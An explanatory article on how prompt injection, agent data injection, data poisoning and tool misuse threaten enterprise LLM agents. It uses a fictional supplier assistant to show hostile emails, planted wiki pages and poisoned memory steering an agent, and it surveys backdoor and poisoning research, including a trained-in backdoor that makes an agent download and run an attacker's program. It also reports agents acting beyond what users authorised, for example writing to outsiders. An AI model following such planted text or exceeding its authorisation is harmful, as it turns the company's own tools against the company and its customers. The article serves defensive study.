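# Prompt injection, data poisoning and tool misuse as combined threats in enterprise LLM applications

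## What does an enterprise LLM application do with untrusted content?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An enterprise LLM application is a service that a company builds around such a model to answer questions about the company's data and do routine work for staff or customers. Many of these services now read material from outside the company, search internal records, and use other software to send email, change database entries and request web pages. Prompt injection, data poisoning and tool misuse are three ways an outsider can turn such a service against the company that runs it.

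Prompt injection, data poisoning and tool misuse all start from untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. A company can rarely keep it out. Suppliers' emails are untrusted content, for example, and many enterprise LLM applications are built to read them.

### One request, step by step

A fictional wholesaler of hotel and restaurant supplies runs a support assistant for its own staff. Dana, who works in customer support, asks it to find out when Brandt Ceramics will deliver the late coffee mugs for the Hotel Miramar, correct the order, and let the hotel know.

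Dana's request is only a small part of what the model reads. Before each output, the application assembles a *context*, which is everything the model receives as input. The context starts with the *system prompt*, the wholesaler's developers' standing instructions on the assistant's purpose, rules and tools. A *tool* is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself. The assistant's *memory*, the notes it saved in earlier sessions, comes next, followed by Dana's request.

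The model produces only text, so it can't open a mailbox itself. It can write a tool call, in effect a line that names the mail-search tool and the words to look for. Ordinary software then runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model reads the context again, now with an email from Brandt in it, and chooses the next step. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe this loop as the common workflow of AI agents, which call a tool, take in the response, and repeat until the model judges the task complete. An *agent* is an LLM that works this way.

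The model handles the mug order in six tool calls. It reads Brandt's email, which gives a new shipping date, the 14th. It looks up the order in the database and finds 600 mugs at an agreed price. It then searches the internal wiki and finds the page on late deliveries, under which a customer who waits more than ten days pays no shipping. This kind of search is called *retrieval*, in which the application looks through a document collection and places the best matches in the context. Finally, the model changes the delivery date in the database, writes to the hotel, and saves a note that Brandt's factory closes for the first half of August. When a colleague of Dana's asks about Brandt a week later, that note is in the context from the start.

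*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) explains that without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out. Developers used to need custom software to connect each data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for these connections. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how an MCP server exposes a data source and an AI application connects to it as a client. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. The wholesaler's assistant reaches its mailbox, database and wiki through MCP servers, so its developers can add another source with little work. Each new source may also let more people write to the context.

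The table shows who those people are at the wholesaler and whose permissions the assistant uses. A service account is a login that belongs to the assistant rather than to an employee.

| Part | What it holds | Who can write to it | Permissions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Purpose, rules, tool descriptions | The wholesaler's developers | None; the application loads it |
| Request | The task | Dana and other support staff | The employee's own login |
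| Supplier mailbox | Delay notices, invoices, price lists | Anyone who has the address | Service account; reads the whole mailbox |
| Order database | Customers, addresses, agreed prices, order status | Support staff; customers, through a delivery-instructions box in the web shop | Service account; reads every order, changes any open one |
| Internal wiki | Procedures, contacts, product sheets | All employees, who often paste in suppliers' documents | Service account; reads every page |
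| Notes (memory) | Facts from earlier sessions | The assistant, from anything it has read | Service account; the whole support team shares the notes |
| Outgoing mail | Messages to customers and suppliers | The assistant | The support team's address; can write to anyone |

Untrusted content most obviously enters through the mailbox. The order database and the wiki are easier to overlook. The database sounds internal, but customers fill in one of its fields. In the wiki, a product sheet that an employee has pasted from a supplier's website looks like any other page. Untrusted content can also reach the assistant's notes, even though only the assistant writes them. It bases them on whatever it has just read, and a week later nothing shows that the remark about Brandt's factory came from Brandt.

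Even a single email puts content from different sources into the LLM's context together. Choi and colleagues point out that the mail service generates the sender field and the message identifier, while whoever wrote the message controls the subject line and body.

The assistant's permissions also don't quite match its users' permissions. Dana can change orders only for hotels in her own region, but when she asks the assistant to change an order, it uses a service account that can change any open order.

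### The attacker and the harms

The attacker is an outsider who can send or publish content and needs no password. In the threat model of Choi and colleagues, the attacker cannot change the system prompt or the user's request, and the agent, its tools and the services behind them are all benign and work as intended. The attacker can only write something that the agent will later read, such as an email, a product review or a comment on a shared document. At the wholesaler, the attacker could be anyone who has the supplier address, or a customer of the web shop.

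Insiders can do the same things, often more easily. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks largely from Microsoft's security team, gives the example of a system that treats mail from colleagues as trusted and mail from strangers as untrusted. The system would label a hostile message from a colleague as trusted, because the label depends on the source and not on whether the content is harmful.

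Three kinds of harm count as security failures here. The first is disclosure, such as the Hotel Miramar's agreed prices reaching a competitor. The second is unauthorised change, such as an order being given a new delivery address that nobody at the hotel requested. The third is loss of service, when the assistant stops giving usable answers or makes so many model calls that the company has to switch it off. A silly or rude reply to Dana is embarrassing, but it counts only if it leads to one of these harms.

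### Three threats

**Prompt injection** is content that makes a model follow an attacker's wishes instead of its user's or operator's. As a harmless example, suppose the footer of a supplier's email contains an instruction for automated readers to write their summaries in rhyme. Dana asks for a summary and gets a poem that neither she nor the developers wanted.

Whether a piece of text is an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as on its wording. Chang and colleagues imagine a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat that sentence as content to summarise, but one asked to do everything in the document should send the report. Dana's work is full of such requests because suppliers write to the wholesaler to ask for things.

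**Data poisoning** means planting false or hostile material in a store the service relies on, such as training data, a document collection or memory. Suppose someone at Brandt issues a product sheet that says, as a joke, that the mugs are made in a workshop on the moon, and an employee pastes it into the wiki. The assistant then tells anyone who asks about the mugs that they come from the moon. The sheet contains no instruction, but the false statement is enough to corrupt the assistant's answers until somebody finds and removes it.

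**Tool misuse** is the use of a legitimate tool, with the service's own permissions, for a purpose the user did not intend. For example, Dana asks the assistant what is new from Brandt, and a line in Brandt's latest email prompts it to also send Brandt a thank-you card. The mail tool worked correctly and the account was allowed to send mail, but neither has a way to check whether Dana intended the card to be sent.

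### Where the terms come from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate a text into French and followed a directive contained in the text. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and part of the input runs as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture, in which instructions and data reach the model as one run of text.

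Within days of prompt injection being named, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to every mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to post absurd replies, including a threat to overthrow the president. This was *direct* prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person who talks to the model. The bot only posted replies, so the damage was limited to ridicule.

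*Indirect* prompt injection arrives in material that the application reads. It came to notice with *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier research had assumed that the attacker typed the prompt directly. Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions placed in content an application was likely to retrieve could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications. They sorted the routes by how the text gets in. An attacker can publish it for a search to find, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. Among the consequences they listed were data theft, compromise that persists across sessions, and denial of service. They also raised the possibility of attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up private data and send email.

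That last item fairly describes the wholesaler's assistant. It also fits the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication in one system that Willison has since named the lethal trifecta in *Prompt injection*, his running series of posts.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the step from direct to indirect prompt injection turns the user from the attacker into the victim, and that one poisoned resource can affect every user whose application retrieves it. This also makes an attack harder for a company to trace. If Dana types a malicious prompt, the company knows whose login it was, but if she asks about late mugs and the malicious instructions are in a supplier's email, the logs show an employee doing her job.

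Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. In "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison (2024) defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to its developer's trusted prompt. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as successive steps of one attack, in which prompt injection gets text into the context and jailbreaking then gets the model past its refusals. They add that the second step may be unnecessary if the injected text contains only requests the model would carry out anyway.

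That exception is large in an enterprise application, because no safety training forbids a model to change a delivery date or send a polite email, and the wholesaler bought the assistant to do those things. A model that refuses every request for dangerous information could still send the Hotel Miramar's prices to the wrong address.

Usage is still unsettled. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) admits to having long considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection before changing position. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, the 2025 OWASP list and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. A buyer who reads "prompt injection protection" on a product page therefore has to ask whether the vendor tested for prompt injection or jailbreaking.

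### The OWASP categories

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation. Many companies use its ranked lists of security risks as checklists. It first issued a list for LLM applications in 2023. The current edition, dated 3 August 2026, ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second (OWASP, 2026). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list for agents in December 2025. Both lists include prompt injection, data poisoning and tool misuse, but under different names.

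| Threat | LLM applications (2026) | Agentic applications (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1. Prompt injection | ASI01 Agent goal hijack |
| Data poisoning | 5. Data and model poisoning; 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning |
| Tool misuse | 3. Excessive agency | ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation |

The match is loose in places. Excessive agency means that an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, and tool misuse can result from it. The service account that may change any open order is excessive agency even when no one is attacking the system. The ninth entry covers the search technology behind retrieval and memory. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists poisoned search results and leaks between customers who share a system among that technology's dangers. Loss of service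 falls mostly under the sixth entry, unbounded consumption, which covers uncontrolled use of the model that disrupts a service or makes it unaffordable.

OWASP's definitions are also wider than the ones above because they include accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, under the 2026 wording, even a legitimate user's input counts as prompt injection if it alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, which summarises the agentic list, gives ambiguous prompts as a cause of tool misuse, alongside excessive privileges and poisoned inputs.

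The rankings still rest mainly on a vote among practitioners, though for the 2026 edition OWASP also compared the vote with thousands of real incidents. The two matched most closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, according to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, one of the list's supporters. They differed sharply on prompt injection, which Infosecurity Magazine reports would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had seldom tried.

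## How can text in a document act as a command?

The model receives the system prompt, Dana's request and Brandt's email joined into a single sequence of *tokens* (short pieces of text, often parts of words), although the wholesaler's developers think of them as separate. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence and repeats. Every token already in the sequence can influence the result, including those a stranger wrote.

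Applications put role tags around each piece of text in the model's input to label it as the system prompt, the user's request, tool output or the model's own earlier text. These roles are ranked. A system prompt outranks a user's request, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. The model learns in training to give the tags weight, and nothing outside the model enforces the ranking.

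In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much weight a model gives to role tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages in which the model reasoned to itself registered as reasoning at 85% on average. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text, so the result depended on the style of the text and the tags made almost no difference.

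Text in a user's style also registered mostly as user text inside tool-output tags, where indirect prompt injections arrive. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but the researchers measured the confusion before the model produced any output, so it can't be a by-product of the attack's success. The finding is a problem for the wholesaler because its suppliers often sound like users. A request to confirm a new delivery date reads much the same whether Dana or Brandt wrote it.

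Developers can train a model to rank its sources better. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict. The model's average score on 16 benchmarks of correct ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Such training makes failures less likely but doesn't rule them out, and an attacker who fails once can usually send another email.

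### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which has a reliable fix called the *parameterised query*. Suppose the wholesaler's web shop looks up orders by customer name. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the name, and sends the name separately. The database fills the gap with the name but never interprets it as part of the command. If an attacker enters a command instead of a name, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds no orders, so the program doesn't have to recognise hostile input.

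LLM applications process instructions and retrieved text as one sequence, so text in a document can act as a command. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running untrusted code. They found that text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page a user had open, even when the user couldn't see the text. They also noted that some systems filtered what users typed but not what the application retrieved. Earlier attacks on machine-learning systems had typically required technical skill and some control over the model, but this one required little of either. The products have changed since then, but they still combine instructions and retrieved text in this way.

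Brodt and colleagues attribute both kinds of injection to a lack of separation between instructions and input. A database, however, responds to the same attack in the same way each time, while an LLM's response can vary from run to run, so one failed attack is weak evidence that the application is safe. The damage from an attack on a database usually stays there, but an attack on an LLM can affect anything the application has permission to access, which at the wholesaler includes the outgoing mail.

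The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison can lead developers to expect an equivalent fix. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that there may never be one. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. An LLM has no such distinction because it only predicts the next token. Researchers try to add one by detecting injections, training models to rank instructions, or marking data as data, but the underlying technology still lacks it.

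David C suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a highly privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but on this view they can only make an LLM's confusion rarer and limit the damage. If the remaining risk is more than a company can accept, an LLM may be unsuitable for the task.

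This argument applies to current models, and David C describes it as "a good chance", not a certainty. A future architecture might give data its own channel, but even that wouldn't solve the problem as fully as it does for SQL. In a web shop, a customer's name should never change what the database does. Dana, however, wants the assistant to act on Brandt's email, for example by correcting an order when the email gives a new shipping date.

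### Agent data injection

Once data can affect the assistant's actions, it matters which data the model relies on, so Choi and colleagues divide the context more finely. *I* is the instructions, which at the wholesaler are the system prompt and Dana's request. *D* is the data an agent gathers as it works, and it is either trusted or untrusted. Trusted data, *D_T*, comes from the tools and services themselves, like an email's sender field. Untrusted data, *D_U*, is whatever outsiders can control, like the email's body. The attacker adds text, *D_A*, to the untrusted data, and the attack works if the model responds as though that text were part of the instructions or the trusted data.

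In *instruction injection*, the familiar kind, it responds as though the text had been among the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I + D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The left side shows what the model received. The right side shows an input that would have led to almost the same output. In *agent data injection*, the category that Choi and colleagues introduce, the attacker's text ends up among the trusted data:

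LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to change the delivery address on the Hotel Miramar's order if the hotel's purchasing manager has confirmed a new one. An attacker has emailed a different address, and the model wrongly attributes the email to the manager. It then follows Dana's instruction and changes the delivery address to the attacker's. The attacker hasn't replaced Dana's instruction with another, so a defence that looks for such a replacement won't detect the attack.

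Choi and colleagues first tested six models in isolation, all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and dating from the second half of 2025. They prepared 157 cases from seven kinds of tool output, such as emails, calendar entries and comments, and asked simple questions about them, such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON, a common text format that labels each value with its field name, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on a simplified format for web pages.

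The second test used a complete agent, running GPT-5.2 on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no added defence, 935 instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and 108 agent data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time. When Choi and colleagues added defences, instruction injections succeeded 0% to 0.7% of the time, depending on the defence, while agent data injections succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Only a strict form of data-flow tracking, which follows each value from its source to its use, stopped all the agent data injections, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

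One failed defence, a filter that scans incoming text, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. Another used an AI model to check whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 data injections through because the actions did fit the request.

The contrast between 0.7% and 50% probably overstates how well the defences handle instruction injection. The 935 instruction injections came from AgentDojo, a benchmark public since 2024, so developers have had time to prepare for attacks like them, whereas agent data injection was new. The agent test covered only one model, but it does show that a system can be good at keeping known injections out of *I* and still accept false entries in *D_T* about half the time.

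### Attacks that keep to the user's task

Late in 2026, two benchmarks appeared for attacks that keep the user's task but alter its result. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that turns planning notes into a public announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m. An attacker who can add to the notes might try to make the assistant print something unrelated instead, or write the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. Anyone who saw the unrelated text would know something had gone wrong, but the announcement with the wrong time looks normal. Gong and colleagues call this second kind of attack *near-target* prompt injection.

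They tested seven models on ten sets of language tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents. Each model faced the same attacks, with three attempts per task. The baseline attacks had fixed targets from an existing benchmark, such as an advertisement or a false error message. The near-target attacks were meant to produce either an incorrect answer or a harmful one. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

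| Model | Fixed target | Near target, incorrect | Near target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 |

Even though its developers trained Meta-SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection, it resisted nearly all the fixed-target attacks but gave incorrect answers on more than a third of the tasks. Models working as agents with tools showed the same pattern. On AgentDojo, attacks that aimed to cause an incorrect step succeeded at 7.5% to 32.4% of the positions tested, compared with 1.5% to 5.9% for fixed-target attacks.

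These figures may overstate the risk in practice. The model that wrote the near-target attacks could see a correct answer to each task, which an outsider usually can't. The tested models ran with reasoning switched off or set low wherever that setting applied, and they might do better with more reasoning. An attacker also wants a particular result, and many of the wrong answers in the benchmark would be of no use to anyone. Gong and colleagues say they haven't shown that near-target attacks work better when the attacker has already chosen a goal. They have shown that a low score on the older attacks is a poor guide to the score on the newer ones.

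The near-target attacks still contained instructions. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) do not require them in *Beyond Instruction Override*, a benchmark from Amazon. They count planted content as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, however it is worded. In their main example, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives a figure of $1,074.99. An agent that accepts the buyer's figure still settles the dispute, using the right tool for the right customer, but refunds $175 too much.

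A source's authority depends on the question. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, the buyer would be the proper source, and a lie about the damage would be misinformation, not injection. At the wholesaler, Brandt has the authority to say when Brandt will ship, but not what discount the Hotel Miramar gets.

Zhang and colleagues built 90 such cases and argued for the same harmful result in up to six ways, such as naming the desired outcome, inventing a rule or misstating the current facts. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models. With a defence that detects and removes suspicious text, the success rate was 2.4% for attacks that named the outcome, 9.5% for those that misstated what a value meant and 12.1% for those that misstated the current facts. Restricting which tools the agent could call, and with what values, hardly helped, with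 a success rate of 15.4%, because the attacks used tools the task needed anyway.

Six of the seven models that Gong and colleagues tested are newer than these five, so current models might resist more. But the agents had help they wouldn't get in an office, because every request named the record or procedure that settled the disputed point. Dana's request about the mugs, for example, doesn't specify whom to believe about what.

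All these attacks are hard to recognise because they look like ordinary work. The planted text is on the user's topic, the agent calls the tools it would have called anyway, and the user gets roughly what they asked for. To catch a false delivery date in an email, for example, a filter or a human reader would have to know the right date, or at least who is entitled to set it, and neither can be determined from the email's wording.

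Most testing hasn't included attacks like this. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine widely used benchmarks by nine properties, including whether an injection stays on the user's topic and whether it leaves the original task intact. Most of the benchmarks covered only a small part of the range, and even all nine combined had no test for 13% of the possible pairings of categories.

### Would better instruction-following remove the problem?

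Some might argue that these failures happen because the models are immature, and that a model that followed instructions well enough would do what Dana wants and ignore everyone else.

General skill at following instructions doesn't guarantee this. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that models with better instruction-following were in some cases easier to attack, which makes sense if the skill applies to any instruction in the context. The objection must therefore be the narrower claim that models will learn whose instructions count. The training by Guo and colleagues moves them in that direction, but agent data injection succeeds against a model that already follows the right person's instructions.

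Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the hard part is judgement. They imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Such a statement is normal in a refund request, so the assistant has to judge whether it's true. An assistant that disregards all such statements will also disregard real approvals.

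To test this, they wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one version the clause claimed some authority for the assistant to act, and in the other it didn't. Two of Meta's injection-detection filters could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The filters received only the email, so they could not check what the user had authorised, which is the point Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make.

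They also gave the emails to two versions of Llama 3.3, one of which its developers had trained against prompt injection. When the user had authorised only reading, the ordinary version still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and the specially trained version replied to 88.2%. The rates for the neutral emails were nearly as high, at 49.8% and 85.1%, so the false claims made only a small difference. Mostly, the models went beyond what the user had asked for regardless of such claims. Llama 3.3 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

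Their general argument applies to any model. An agent may see exactly the same input whether the head of department has approved a refund or an attacker has invented the approval. It must then act with the same probability, *p*, in both cases, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. Training can't reduce one error rate without raising the other by the same amount.

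The proof doesn't establish that such pairs of situations always exist. That depends on what the agent can check. If it can look up the approval, ask the user or verify a digital signature, it can tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect claims that an agent can't check to become more common as agents work with less supervision. A company can partly control how often its own agent faces such claims by choosing what the agent may act on.

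Clear instructions also help more than the paper's title suggests. In another of its tests, a colleague's email combined a task the assistant was allowed to do with a request to write to someone outside the company, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of 100 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, both rates fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

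The objection is right about much of the problem. A better model makes fewer mistakes when the user can state the rule and the agent can tell whether a case falls under it, but it can't make up for a missing fact. Dana could tell the assistant never to change a delivery address without an approval in the order database. Even a model that followed her instruction perfectly would be only as reliable as that database, and customers of the web shop can write in one of its fields.

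## How can an attacker corrupt the data the service relies on?

An attacker who can't get the assistant to disobey Dana can try to change the data it works from. Besides her request, the assistant depends on the text its model learned from, the documents it searches and the notes it saved earlier. An attacker who corrupts one of these doesn't need to time the attack. A hostile email matters only when the assistant reads it, but a false wiki page can affect every employee who asks about its subject while it stays up.

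Poisoning and prompt injection overlap because a planted document can carry false facts, instructions or both. If Brandt's product sheet contained an instruction to answer in rhyme as well as the joke about the moon, it would also be an indirect prompt injection whenever the assistant retrieved it. Anyone who cleans the wiki has to look for false facts as well as instructions, because a search for suspicious instructions will miss the joke even if it finds the instruction to rhyme.

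The stores differ in who can write to them and in how hard they are to clean.

| Store | Who can write to it | How long the corruption lasts | Whom it reaches | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model developer's training data | Anyone who can post on web pages that the developer collects | As long as the model stays in use | Every customer of that model | The developer retrains the model, or the customer switches to another |
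| The wholesaler's own fine-tuning data | Anyone whose messages or ratings go into it | Until the wholesaler stops using the tuned model | Everyone who uses the assistant | Return to the earlier model, clean the data and train again |
| Documents for retrieval | Employees, and outsiders whose text they paste in | Until someone deletes the document and its entry in the search index | Anyone whose question brings it up | Delete it, then check what the assistant did with it |
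| Memory | The assistant, from anything it has read | Until someone deletes the note or it expires | The whole support team, which shares the notes | Delete the note and any later notes based on it |

### Training data

In *pretraining*, a developer trains a model to predict text, using an enormous collection that comes mostly from the public web. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and behave well. A company that uses the model can add its own *fine-tuning* on a smaller set of examples.

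Attackers who poison training data usually want to plant a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in its context. Earlier research assumed that attackers needed to control a fixed percentage of the data to do this. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because even a tiny percentage of their training data is a huge number of documents.

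Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

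A hundred poisoned documents were too few to backdoor any model, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

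The backdoor in the study produced gibberish, a mild harm that the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without any post-training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, and in a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic adds in its own account of the study that attackers' main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training set, rather than the number of documents they need. Attackers also have to commit to their documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model, which gives the defender some advantage.

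Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a document planted through a website's comment section would get in. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of such pages they replaced the comments with planted text, then ran the copies through a standard cleaning process. The planted text survived the conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for language and quality:

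0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final collection has to try about 190,000 pages. That is feasible with automated posting, but the real number is probably higher because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and so couldn't count the comments that spam filters and moderators would have stopped.

They also tested whether such comments change a model's behaviour. When comments praising one brand over a rival made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured that brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points, and larger models generally kept less of the effect.

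In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a backdoor that survived later training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a folder name containing a certain company's name, which could easily occur in an ordinary request from that company's staff.

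With this trigger, the largest agent issued the harmful command for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The agents had 32 attempts at each request and one harmful command was enough to count, so the single-attempt rate would be lower. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command and did as well as clean models on tests of ability, so a company that evaluated one in the usual way would have found nothing wrong.

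It isn't clear why larger models lost the brand preference but kept the backdoor. Post-training may affect a mild preference differently from a fixed response to a trigger. The 92.7% result shouldn't be combined with the well-known figure of 250 documents, because it came from a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, with a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% at the full 0.1% rate. They did only one training run per rate. Commercial models are much larger than any of these and would be more vulnerable if the trend with size continues.

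The wholesaler can't inspect or clean its vendor's training data, and it can't easily repair the model. According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences against poisoning, nobody yet knows how to effectively remove a backdoor that a deployed model learned in fine-tuning. The wholesaler can change models, and it can limit what any model can do. Hu and colleagues favour such limits because, whatever the trigger, the harmful command still has to pass through ordinary software that can block it.

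### Training on tickets and feedback

A company creates a similar exposure itself when it trains a model on text or ratings from outsiders. For example, the wholesaler might fine-tune its model every month on resolved support tickets, half of each written by customers, to teach the assistant the house style. Or it might open the assistant to customers and train on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If it instead used the vendor's model unchanged and only had the assistant search the tickets, a hostile ticket could still mislead the assistant, but deleting the ticket would end its influence.

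A large volume of legitimate tickets doesn't necessarily protect the company. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000.

An attacker may need only the ability to vote on a model's responses. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user without special access could teach a 7-billion-parameter model a false claim. The user got the model to produce the claim and upvoted it. After a few hundred such interactions and a round of training, the model repeated the claim to all users. To test the limits of this kind of training, they also made 10% of a 2,000-example training set poisoned. The model then chose the false claim in 97%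 of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 63%. Hostile voters would be a much smaller share on a service with many honest ones, although the results on fine-tuning suggest that share may not matter much. The attack depends on the provider training on votes without checking them.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a company can miss poisoned data if it tests each new batch of tickets by training a model on that batch alone. The researchers had a copy of Qwen3-8B, another small open model, write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German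 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt didn't mention him.

The proposed explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in those lists ties the odd behaviour to the name rather than to the task. The harmless lists show the same task without the name or the behaviour, which makes the name the best predictor. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data, and unrelated material weakened the effect. Support tickets resemble one another, so they may meet this condition.

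So the wholesaler should test the model after training it on the full mixture. Even that test will reveal a backdoor only if one of the test cases contains the trigger.

### The document collection

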